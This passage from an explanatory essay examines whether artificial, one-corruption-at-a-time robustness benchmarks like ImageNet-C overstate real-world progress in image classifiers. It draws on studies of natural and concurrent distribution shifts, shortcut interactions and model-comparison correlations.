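# Do Artificial, One-Factor-at-a-Time Robustness Benchmarks Overstate Progress?

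## What these benchmarks test and what the concern is

A robustness benchmark is a set of test data for measuring how well a machine-learning model performs when its inputs differ from its training examples. Much of the work concerns image recognition, where researchers usually degrade ordinary photographs by computer (blurring them, adding grain or painting fog over them) and count how many the model still labels correctly. Models have improved a great deal on such tests since 2018. Researchers disagree about how much of that improvement carries over outside the laboratory, where nobody controls what changes or how many things change at once.

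The general name for the problem is distribution shift: a difference between the data a model trained on and the data on which people later test or use it. Wildlife monitoring gives a plain case. A conservation group hangs camera traps (fixed cameras that heat or movement sets off) in a forest, trains a model to name the species in each photograph, and a year later hangs more cameras in the next valley. The animals are mostly the same. But as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues point out in *WILDS* (2020), illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative numbers of each animal all vary drastically from one camera trap to another. They turned a real collection of this sort, 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, into a test by keeping some cameras out of the training data altogether. David, Kundaje and colleagues, in *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides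 of a talk on the same project, give the cost of the move: 47.0% on cameras the model had trained on, 31.0% on cameras it had not. (The score is macro F1, which penalises both wrong identifications and missed animals, and gives a rare species as much weight as a common one.)

A group that tested only on its old cameras would have missed the sixteen-point gap, which is why testing under shift is useful. The gap is not typical, though, since Koh and colleagues picked their ten datasets partly because performance fell on them. The slides also include a shift from day to night in driving scenes, where a sufficiently diverse training set prevented any substantial drop.

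A natural distribution shift occurs in unmodified data, such as photographs taken in a new location. Researchers create a synthetic shift by altering existing data or generating new data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use "synthetic" only for alterations of existing images. The broader definition here also includes images from rendering software and text-to-image models, both of which *CNS-Bench* (2025) lists among the image sources for robustness tests.

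Making the data is much cheaper than collecting it. To test its model in real fog, the conservation group must wait for foggy mornings and then pay someone to label the photographs. Painting fog onto existing photographs takes an afternoon, and each one keeps its label and can be compared with the clear original. The group can also change the fog and nothing else. A single-factor test changes one property of the data and keeps the rest fixed. In a concurrent shift, two or more properties change at once, as they do in the next valley.

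### How ImageNet-C works

The benchmark at the centre of the dispute is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, introduced it, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, replaced that paper but kept the construction. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and took the validation images, which models do not train on. Then they wrote programs for fifteen corruptions, meaning artificial degradations of an image:

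- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. The code varies the effect where possible, so no two fog clouds are the same. Each image gets one corruption, plus a trace of compression because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files.

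To score a model $f$ on a corruption $c$, they add up its error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Fog obscures objects more than a change in brightness does, and dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average. The average over all fifteen corruptions is called the mean corruption error, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scores 76.7.

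That number looks less impressive beside the results on clean photographs, where ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% and AlexNet has one of 43.5%. ResNet-50 makes 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet on clean photographs and, on average, 77% as many on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also scored models by accuracy drop (accuracy on the ordinary test set minus accuracy on the shifted one) instead of total errors, and found that the ResNets did no better than AlexNet. They attributed most of the apparent gain in robustness to better overall accuracy. So from the beginning, a falling score on ImageNet-C could mean that a model had become more robust, or merely that it had become better at recognising objects.

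The 2018 paper nonetheless claimed that research that improves performance on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions are "varied and great in number". There is evidence that variety matters. Earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur did not protect a model against other kinds. When Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned up the images with a standard noise-removal filter, the mean corruption error rose from 76.7 to 82.1, apparently because the filter slightly smoothed pictures that had no noise in them. A test with noise alone could have missed the damage. They also told researchers not to train on the fifteen corruptions, since the benchmark was meant to test how models deal with something new.

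Variety of this kind has limits, and the formal definition in the 2019 paper makes them easy to locate. Corruption robustness, on that definition, is a model's expected accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, and the weight on each corruption $c$ approximates how often it occurs in the real world. Nothing here requires $c$ to be artificial, and nothing stops $c$ from being fog plus motion blur plus poor light. ImageNet-C fills the set with fifteen computer effects, gives them equal weight, and includes no deliberate combinations. Yet the paper opens by praising human vision for coping with snow, blur, pixelation and "novel combinations of these".

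ImageNet-C still became the de facto standard, according to Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) in *LAION-C*. They object that its distortions may already be familiar to current models. A shift is a relation between two sets of data, so the same test images can be a shift for one model but not for another. Models of the ImageNet era trained on fairly clean photographs, whereas current ones train on huge collections scraped from the web, where blur, noise and compression artefacts are everywhere. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore only mean that the model has seen such pictures before. Li and colleagues built a replacement from six distortions that are rare on the web, including mosaics, glitch effects and overlaid stickers. This restores the novelty, but the images are even less like anything a camera in a forest would record, and the benchmark still applies one distortion at a time.

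### Two claims inside one concern

Critics of tests like ImageNet-C often make two claims together, that the tests are artificial and that they are simpler than the real world. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The *realism claim* is that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones. Suppose the conservation group adds artificial fog to its old photographs and finds a training method that works well on them. Real fog thickens with distance, but a fog texture laid over a flat picture does not, so the method may fail on photographs taken in real fog.

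The *combination claim* is that a model that is robust to individual changes may not be robust when those changes occur together. For example, the group's model might handle real fog and real dusk well separately but fail in fog at dusk.

Either claim can be true while the other is false, and the remedies differ. If only the realism claim holds, the group needs real photographs but can collect them one condition at a time. If only the combination claim holds, it can keep using artificial effects and apply several to the same image, such as fog and darkness, which costs almost nothing.

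The table sorts four test designs by the two distinctions.

| | One property changes | Several properties change at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic shift** | ImageNet-C: photographs with one corruption each | Computer-generated shapes with several attributes shifted between training and test |
| **Natural shift** | Storefront photographs split by country, year or camera | Wildlife cameras at new sites, with new light, scenery and animal frequencies |

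People tend to forget the off-diagonal cells. For the storefronts, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) used unmodified street-level photographs and varied one recorded attribute at a time. *OOD-CV* (2021) has a similar aim and groups real photographs by the individual factor that differs. The generated shapes come from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), where the training images could, for instance, tie an object's colour to its shape and also leave out some of the backgrounds that appear in the test.

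The table's columns are less clearly separated than its rows. Country is a single entry in a photograph's records, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that the French storefronts differ noticeably in architecture and shop design, so changing the country changes several features of the image. Painted fog also both lowers contrast and washes out colour. Whether a test varies one factor therefore depends on the list of factors someone drew up beforehand. The literature is also inconsistent. Jeon and colleagues cite *WILDS* among studies of single shifts, then use its wildlife cameras as their example of a real concurrent shift.

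Many studies compare the top left of the table with the bottom right. Taori and colleagues, for example, compare corruptions of the ImageNet-C type with natural test sets such as ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in unusual positions, against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints. If robustness to the first doesn't carry over to the second, the reason may be that the changes in the second set are real, that more things change at once, or both. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly complained in 2020 that existing datasets varied time, camera and location together "in unspecified ways", which made it hard to draw conclusions.

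To test one claim at a time, a study has to change either the row or the column of the table, but not both. The group could test realism by comparing painted fog with real fog at the same camera. To test combination, it could paint fog on one copy of its photographs, blur a second copy, do both to a third, and check whether the third result can be predicted from the other two. This second test needs no new photographs.

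Almost any model will score lower in the next valley than in the original one, so a low score there doesn't by itself show that the benchmark is flawed. Progress is about differences between models. It carries over if the model that does better in painted fog also does better in the next valley by a similar margin, even if both scores fall. If the margin shrinks to nothing, the benchmark overstated the progress. If the order reverses, the group has chosen the wrong model.

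### Critics and defenders

Taori and colleagues are the main proponents of the realism claim. They compared 204 models and concluded that existing measures of synthetic robustness were "at most weakly predictive" of robustness on the natural shifts then available. Koh and colleagues agree that robustness to synthetic shifts need not transfer to natural ones. They want natural benchmarks alongside synthetic ones, which they value because "well-defined and isolated shifts" allow clean analysis and controlled experiments.

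Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, object that the standard tests rely on "predefined or synthetic alterations". They report that progress on standard benchmarks was up to 2.5 times as fast as progress on photographs of household objects from around the world. The standard benchmarks in their table of progress rates are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-Rendition and ObjectNet, which all consist of unmodified images. The table does not include ImageNet-C, so the result is not evidence about artificial corruptions. The gap is between natural shifts, which counts against the view that real photographs alone would solve the problem.

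Jeon and colleagues give the fullest statement of the combination claim. They argue that most evaluations use a single shift, while deployed systems may meet several at once, such as a self-driving car in a place with different driving etiquette, unfamiliar surroundings and different weather. They found that concurrent shifts usually do more damage than single ones, but also that a method which helps with one shift tends to help with others. The second finding gives some support to using single-factor tests to choose between methods. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) apply the argument to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which act on camera images and a written instruction. They argue that average success rates from one-at-a-time tests are not enough to show how a robot behaves when disturbances occur together.

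Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the best-known defence of these benchmarks. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every robustness intervention (a training method or design change meant to make a model hold up better under shift) that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. They called ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Because the test compares artificial blur with real blur, it is fairly direct evidence, at least for blur, against the claim that artificial corruptions are too unrealistic to be informative. It doesn't test combinations of factors. The same paper reports that no method helped consistently across all the natural shifts it covered.

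Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, defend synthetic tests for models that label every pixel of a street scene. Across models, the average score on the fifteen corruptions correlated at 0.759 with the score on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. The correlation between scores on artificial and real snow was 0.867, but for fog it was only 0.349. Part of the overall correlation probably arises because better models do better on everything, an effect that comparing raw scores does not remove.

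Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, take a middle position. They accept that natural shifts generally change many attributes at once, and infer that a synthetic benchmark should cover as many kinds of change as possible, while still applying only one to each image. To test this, they sorted forty corruptions into six categories, built thousands of small benchmarks from them, and compared accuracy drops across 21 models. Benchmarks of six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.695 with robustness on ObjectNet. The average rose to 0.757 when each of the six corruptions came from a different category.

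## Why success on separate factors need not add up

Real conditions come in combinations: as Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, point out, rain, fog and bright sun can all occur at the same time. But combinations are only one of four reasons why a benchmark score could rise faster than success in use:

- The tested factors are a small sample of the ones that matter.
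- The factors interact, so their joint effect is not what the separate effects suggest.
- A method that helps with the tested factor makes the model worse at others.
- The model looks stable because it ignores the input that the test varies.

Only interaction strictly requires a combined test to detect it. More and better single-factor tests would expose much of the rest.

### An invented example: fog at dusk

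Suppose the conservation group's model names the animal correctly in 95% of clear daytime photographs, in 80% of photographs of the same scenes in fog, and in 70% of those taken at dusk. These three figures don't determine how accurate it will be in fog at dusk.

| How the failures relate | Calculation | Success in fog at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Fog removes the same share of successes at dusk as by day | 95 × (80/95) × (70/95) | about 59% |
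| The model fails in fog only on scenes where it also fails at dusk | the lower of 80 and 70 | 70% |
| Fog and dusk cause failures on different scenes | 95 − 15 − 25 | 55% |
| Fog hides one cue, dusk hides another, and the model needs either | separate scores are no guide | possibly near 0% |

The first three rows are based on the assumption that the model succeeds in fog at dusk on exactly those scenes where it succeeds both in fog alone and at dusk alone. If that holds, and neither fog nor dusk makes the model succeed on a scene it got wrong in clear daylight, the joint rate must lie between 55% and 70%. A benchmark that averages the two separate scores would report 75%, which is above that range. So the average can overstate joint success even when combining the factors causes no failures beyond those each causes alone.

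An interaction is the difference between the measured result and the one predicted from the separate effects, so its size depends on the prediction rule. A measured rate of 57% would be worse than the multiplication rule predicts but better than the subtraction rule predicts. Anyone who reports an interaction therefore has to say which rule they used.

The last row looks extreme, but the mechanism is ordinary. Fog blurs outlines and dusk drains colour. A model that can recognise a deer from either will cope fairly well with each condition and have nothing left when both occur. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a precise version for shortcuts, meaning features such as the background that go with the right answer in the training data but not in general. In this simplified model every feature adds a fixed amount to a score or subtracts it, and the answer is correct when the total is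 positive:

$$M(F) = s_c + \sum_{j \notin F} s_j - \sum_{j \in F} s_j$$

Here $s_c$ is the weight of the real evidence, $s_j$ is the weight of shortcut $j$, and $F$ is the set of shortcuts that currently point to the wrong answer. Suppose the real evidence has a weight of 1 and each of two shortcuts has a weight of 2. If one shortcut is misleading, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the answer is right. If both are misleading, the total is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, and the answer is wrong. A model with these weights would make no errors when either shortcut is tested separately, but would get every example wrong when both are tested together.

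Something like this happens in trained networks. When Alavi gave image classifiers eight redundant shortcuts, a test that altered one shortcut at a time and counted changed answers detected nothing in three of five training runs. The best evidence on the other side also comes from Alavi, who used a cat-or-dog task with four shortcuts (a patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating). There, the effects of single changes predicted accuracy under combined changes almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). The prediction used each change's effect on each image, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't record. One-at-a-time experiments may therefore hold more information about combinations than benchmarks usually report, at least in a setting this simple.

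### When the better model is the worse one

A second model might also score 95% in clear daylight but only 72% in fog and 68% at dusk, so the first model does better on both separate tests. If the first model's failures in fog and at dusk fall on different scenes, it could score 55% in fog at dusk, while the second model, failing on nearly the same scenes in both conditions, could score 66%. The ranking would then reverse only because the two models differ in how much their failures overlap.

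Large gaps on separate tests, however, are more likely than small ones to remain when the factors are combined. If the second model had scored 50% at dusk, it could not have scored above 50% in fog at dusk under the same assumption, so the first model would still have led.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), the ranking of two networks reversed when two misleading cues were combined. The images showed cars pasted onto urban or rural backgrounds, each with an urban or rural object beside it. In training, the background and the object usually matched the type of car. An ordinary network lost 15.3 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading and 11.2 when only the object was. A network trained with EIIL, a method that estimates which images contain a shortcut and corrects for it, lost 4.2 and 24.7 points. Averaged over these two tests, the ordinary network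 looks slightly better, but when both cues were misleading it lost 69.2 points and the EIIL network lost 44.9.

### Fifteen corruptions are a small sample

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, acknowledge that real data may vary in an "extremely large" set of attributes, but ImageNet-C covers only fifteen. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suggest treating each corruption as one test example. ImageNet-C is then a test set of fifteen examples, and few researchers would trust a result on so few without a second, held-out set.

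The second set contains ten corruptions, chosen from 30 new ones as the least similar to ImageNet-C, as measured by a neural network's internal features. Their severities were adjusted until an ordinarily trained network had about the same error rate on both sets (58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set). Data augmentation methods train a network on altered copies of the training images as well as the originals. Every such method tested did worse on the new set than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds square patches of noise, cut errors by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new set. AutoAugment, which uses a broader mix of simple alterations, cut them by 3.1 points on ImageNet-C and 2.0 on the new set, where it outperformed Patch Gaussian. Even those small gains on the new set depended on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, both methods would have performed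 practically the same as no special augmentation.

The rule against training on the tested corruptions doesn't prevent this. Mintun and colleagues show that overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something much like motion blur, so a model can be trained for the blur test without seeing the benchmark's own blur.

Some of the progress was real. The strongest combination of methods kept 9.4 points of its 17.1-point gain. Gains carried over between corruptions that look alike, and five models that owed their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation showed no consistent decline. The inflation seems specific to methods whose training resembles the test. All the corruptions are artificial, so the experiment can't show how much of any gain would survive in real conditions.

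### Fixing one weakness can expose another

Training a model on noisy images improves its accuracy on noisy images but can reduce its accuracy on foggy ones. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reported that both noise training and adversarial training (training on images with small alterations computed to make the model misclassify them) substantially reduced accuracy under severe fog and contrast changes. For adversarial training, accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption fell from 85.66% to 55.29%.

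In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) suggest that because noise disturbs fine detail, a model trained on noise learns to rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes disturb. Several of their experiments fit this account. In one that does not, they trained a model on artificial noise with the same balance of coarse and fine variation as the fog corruption, and accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They had more success with AutoAugment, which alters training images in a variety of ways and improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

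The researchers could see the harm done by noise training because their benchmark, a small-image version of ImageNet-C, also tests fog and contrast. This is a reason to test more factors, though not necessarily together.

When Li and colleagues used background labels to train a network not to rely on the background as a shortcut, the damage from a misleading background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the damage from a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. The earlier arithmetic accounts for this. With weights of 1, 2 and 2, the background helped offset a misleading object, giving a total of 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Without the background, the total is 1 − 2 = −1. The network had still not become worse overall, because the damage when both cues were misleading fell from 68.5 points to 56.5.

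Alavi proves that in the simplified model, removing reliance on a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst combination. Experiments with photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, some with a watermark, showed the same pattern. Training that removed the background shortcut lowered accuracy under a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5% to 93.4%. Someone using only the watermark test would have rejected the model that did much better on the worst combination, so single-factor tests can understate progress as well as overstate it.

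### Stability without competence

A model that labels every photograph "deer" loses no accuracy when the weather changes, provided the share of deer stays the same. Its low ordinary accuracy would stop anyone from deploying it, but partial versions of this failure are harder to spot. A model that ignores colour will pass any test that changes only colour, but that counts as robustness only if colour doesn't matter to the task. Wiles and colleagues found that random colour changes during training were essential on two collections of simple shapes and harmful on medical images of cells. Similarly, some robot models ignore their instructions, so they keep working when the instructions change.

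Mason and colleagues measured how similarly a network's internal units responded to different single corruptions, and found that this similarity did not correlate with accuracy on combinations of those corruptions. A test for this kind of false stability must include changes that should alter the answer, such as swapping the animal while keeping the scene the same.

### The case for changing one thing at a time

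Defenders of isolated tests mostly want to know why a model fails, which is hard to learn from a realistic mixture. On storefront photographs collected by Hendrycks and colleagues, a standard network had an error rate of 27.2% when the photographs were like its training data, 28.6% with an older camera, about 28% in earlier years and 56.7% in France. A single test set of old French photographs from the older camera would have produced one high error rate, with no way to tell that the country was responsible for most of it.

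The same design can help decide between hypotheses. Hendrycks and colleagues investigated whether and why augmentation helps with real shifts. It helped on paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, where texture changes, but hardly helped on the storefronts, where texture stays much the same. That pattern, which data mixing these changes could not have shown, supports the idea that augmentation works partly by making models rely less on texture.

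Testing combinations also takes more work. Covering every pair of ImageNet-C's corruptions at every severity would take 2,625 versions of the test images, even ignoring the order of the two corruptions, compared with 75 for single corruptions. Just six corruptions give 1,950 ordered combinations of two or more, of which Mason and colleagues tested 160. Single changes are easy for another laboratory to reproduce exactly. Koh and colleagues accept that simulated data can be an important tool where real data are much harder to obtain.

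Wiles and colleagues go further and call their simple shifts the building blocks of more complex ones. They point out that, for a label $y$ and one other attribute $a$, any shift is a change in $p(y \mid a)$, $p(a)$, or both. This is true of the data, but a model's errors need not combine as neatly as the probabilities do.

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built for diagnosis. It uses generated pictures of a handwritten digit, with six properties controlled independently: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. A network learns to name one property from training data that tie that property to another. For example, every 2 might be blue, every 4 red and every 3 green. The test then breaks the link with images such as a red 2. The other four properties vary freely throughout, and the researchers repeat the experiment for all 30 ordered pairs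 of properties.

When the properties were not linked in the data, the network ResNet-18 identified each one correctly at least 99% of the time, except texture, which reached 62%. When two properties were perfectly linked, the results depended on the pair. If texture was linked to shape, a network trained to identify texture relied on shape instead and scored near zero on the test. A network trained to identify shape did not rely on texture and scored about as well as it had without the link. Natural photographs could hardly reveal this asymmetry, because nobody can arrange for two properties in them to coincide perfectly and then occur separately.

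The benchmark also tests ways to fix the problem. When 5% of the training images broke the link between shape and hue, accuracy on test images that broke it rose from 0 to 98%. Adding new combinations helped less when the tested ones remained absent from training. For scale and hue, adding one, two and three new combinations raised accuracy from 1% to 19%, 42% and 53% respectively. The networks also generally did not apply what they learned about one class to another. Seeing 3s and 4s in both red and green did little to help them recognise 2s in other colours when every 2 in training had been blue.

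Eulig and colleagues admit that success on their benchmark does not directly prove that a model will generalise to real data, and call the suite a "critical diagnosis". That seems right, because a model that can't separate shape from hue in a plain picture of a digit has a fault worth knowing about, however it performs on photographs. But the suite links only two properties at a time, so it can't reveal shortcuts that cause trouble only in combination.

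### What a single-factor score can support

A poor score in simulated fog is fairly firm evidence that the model has trouble with that fog, at those severities, when everything else stays the same. If one model beats another on the same images, it is better at that task. We can conclude less from a good score. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), tests of this type mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, and leave open whether it uses meaningful features.

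Separate scores can also predict performance in use when each photograph has at most one of the tested changes. Alavi derives a guarantee for trained models from tests of single edits, and it covers such mixtures of edits but not compositions, in which one photograph has several. Suppose half the group's photographs are clear, 30% are foggy, 20% were taken at dusk, and none is both foggy and dark. If the test fog is like the real fog, the first model's expected success can be calculated without a joint test as 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 85.5%.

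Now suppose a tenth of the photographs show fog at dusk, while half are still clear, a fifth show only fog and a fifth show only dusk. If joint success can be anywhere from 0 to 70%, overall success must lie between 77.5% and 84.5%. Because the combination is rare, the joint rate changes the average only a little, though the group may care a great deal about the animals it misses in those photographs. In the next valley, where several things differ in nearly every photograph, overall success depends almost entirely on the joint rate, which the separate scores don't provide.

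## Comparing many models on artificial and natural shifts

If corruption tests are a good guide to real conditions, models that do unusually well on corrupted photographs should also do unusually well on real photographs from a new source. Laboratories publish many of their trained models, so researchers can check this without training any themselves. They score a large collection on both kinds of test and see whether the scores rise and fall together. A poor match would suggest that ImageNet-C scores are a poor basis for choosing models for real conditions, but it wouldn't distinguish between the realism claim and the combination claim.

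### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Comparing two models only by their accuracy on shifted photographs can hide which one is more robust. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is ahead on both tests, but it loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses only 5. They would call the first model more robust, because the second owes its narrow lead under shift to being more accurate in general.

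To work out how much accuracy a model ought to keep, they fit a baseline to standard models, meaning those with no robustness intervention and no training data beyond ImageNet. The baseline $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy under shift that a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$ typically reaches. It is a straight line once both accuracies are on a logit scale, which gives more weight to a rise from 90% to 91% than to one from 50% to 51%:

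$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Effective robustness is the accuracy under shift beyond that baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically reach 68% under shift, and those with 90% reach 80%. The 80% model in the example then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the 90% model has −4.

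A high $\rho$ can still be worthless. A training method might lower both accuracies and leave the model above the baseline only because the baseline falls faster. So Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ with the model $f$ it would have been without the intervention:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

If the 80% model came from applying an intervention to a plain model that scored 88% and 77%, its relative robustness would be −2 points, and the user would have been better off with the plain model. A useful intervention should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

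### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. Of these, 78 were standard models and 86 had a robustness intervention, such as data augmentation or adversarial training. Most of the rest had trained on far more data, in some cases a billion Instagram photographs.

The synthetic tests included 38 corruptions of 20 kinds. Eighteen of the kinds appear twice, once computed on the fly and once as the compressed files of the published ImageNet-C. The tests also included four adversarial attacks, computed separately for each model, and a version of ImageNet redrawn in the textures of paintings.

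The comparison used seven natural tests. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. ObjectNet contains photographs of oddly placed objects. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust each provide two tests. One uses single video frames, and the other counts the model as wrong if it misclassifies any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. People had checked the labels in these sets, and in a separate experiment humans did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so harder pictures alone don't explain the models' lower accuracy on ImageNetV2.

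Ordinary accuracy explained practically all the variation in standard models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning accuracy beyond what this baseline predicts, was only weakly correlated with robustness to corruptions (0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation) and almost uncorrelated with robustness to adversarial attacks (−0.05).

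An appendix repeats the calculation for all seven natural tests, with figures for ImageNetV2 that differ by a hundredth from those in the main text:

| Natural test | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with attack robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
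| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Taori and colleagues' summary, "little to no transfer", fits the first two rows and the last, but it seems too strong for the four video rows. A conference reviewer asked why some of the correlations were fairly strong. The paper calls the link between corruptions and single video frames significant and leaves its explanation to future work.

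Adversarial training could plausibly help with the worst nearby frame, because consecutive frames differ by small changes that a person barely notices, much like the changes an adversarial attack makes. Adversarially trained models had high effective robustness there, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points for the ResNet-50 versions. They were steadier from frame to frame than their accuracy would predict, but they got fewer of the worst frames right than the plain network did.

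Some simple augmentations did better on single frames from YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 6.3 points over the plain network and had an effective robustness of 5.4. Training on noise, contrast changes, motion blur and compression together gave a gain of 5.0 points and an effective robustness of 4.8. These artificial changes to training improved performance on real images, but the gains did not recur across the other natural tests. YTBB-Robust is also small, and its categories fit ImageNet's poorly.

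Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were modest. The best model, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the baseline predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness (−0.23). When Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size, or from 1,000 classes to 125, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. The benefit of the larger datasets therefore doesn't seem to come just from having more of the same kind of data.

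### How much weight the low correlation can bear

A low correlation is likely on ImageNetV2 because the models differ little in effective robustness there, ranging from about −1.4 to +2.1 points in the paper's list. Two plain ResNet-50s on that list, with ordinary accuracies of 76.13% and 76.14%, differ by 0.4 points in effective robustness. If nearly identical networks can differ that much, a fair part of the variation is chance, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

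The difference between the gains on corruptions and on new photographs is harder to explain away. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two strong augmentation methods, averaged 58.3% accuracy on the corruptions, about 16 points more than the plain networks. On ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs of the same kinds of object, its effective robustness was only 0.3 to 0.7 points better, depending on which plain ResNet-50 it is compared with.

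The same network does much better on another natural test, ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Its effective robustness there was 10.2 points. The correlation between corruption robustness and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among models with interventions other than adversarial training. Hendrycks and colleagues had introduced both DeepAugment and ImageNet-R in their reply to an early version of the paper. A reviewer of the final version made a related complaint, that the paper sometimes reads as if it covered all natural shifts when it covers a subset, and would have preferred ObjectNet as the leading example. Leading with ObjectNet would not have strengthened the case for corruption benchmarks, since the correlation there is even lower.

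Averaging over corruptions also hides differences between them, because opposite correlations partly cancel out. On the worst nearby frame of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, natural robustness correlated at +0.71 with robustness to the published ImageNet-C noise and at −0.64 with robustness to the published ImageNet-C fog. This looks like the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found, in which training on noise hurts performance in fog. On ImageNetV2, the best single predictor was robustness to brightness changes, with a correlation of 0.56. Yet when Taori and colleagues tested a network trained on brightness changes, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was less than a tenth of a point higher than that of their plain network.

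### Whether more kinds of corruption predict better

Taori and colleagues were careful to say that their result concerned existing averages and did not rule out better ones. Laugros and colleagues looked for better ones by asking which corruptions are near-duplicates. They measured the overlap between two corruptions by training one network on each and seeing how well the protection carried across:

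$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the networks trained on corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, "std" is a network trained only on clean images, and $R_c^m$ is network $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ as a fraction of its clean accuracy. If training on blur gives 50% as much protection against noise as training on noise does, and training on noise gives 30% as much protection against blur as training on blur does, the overlap is 0.4.

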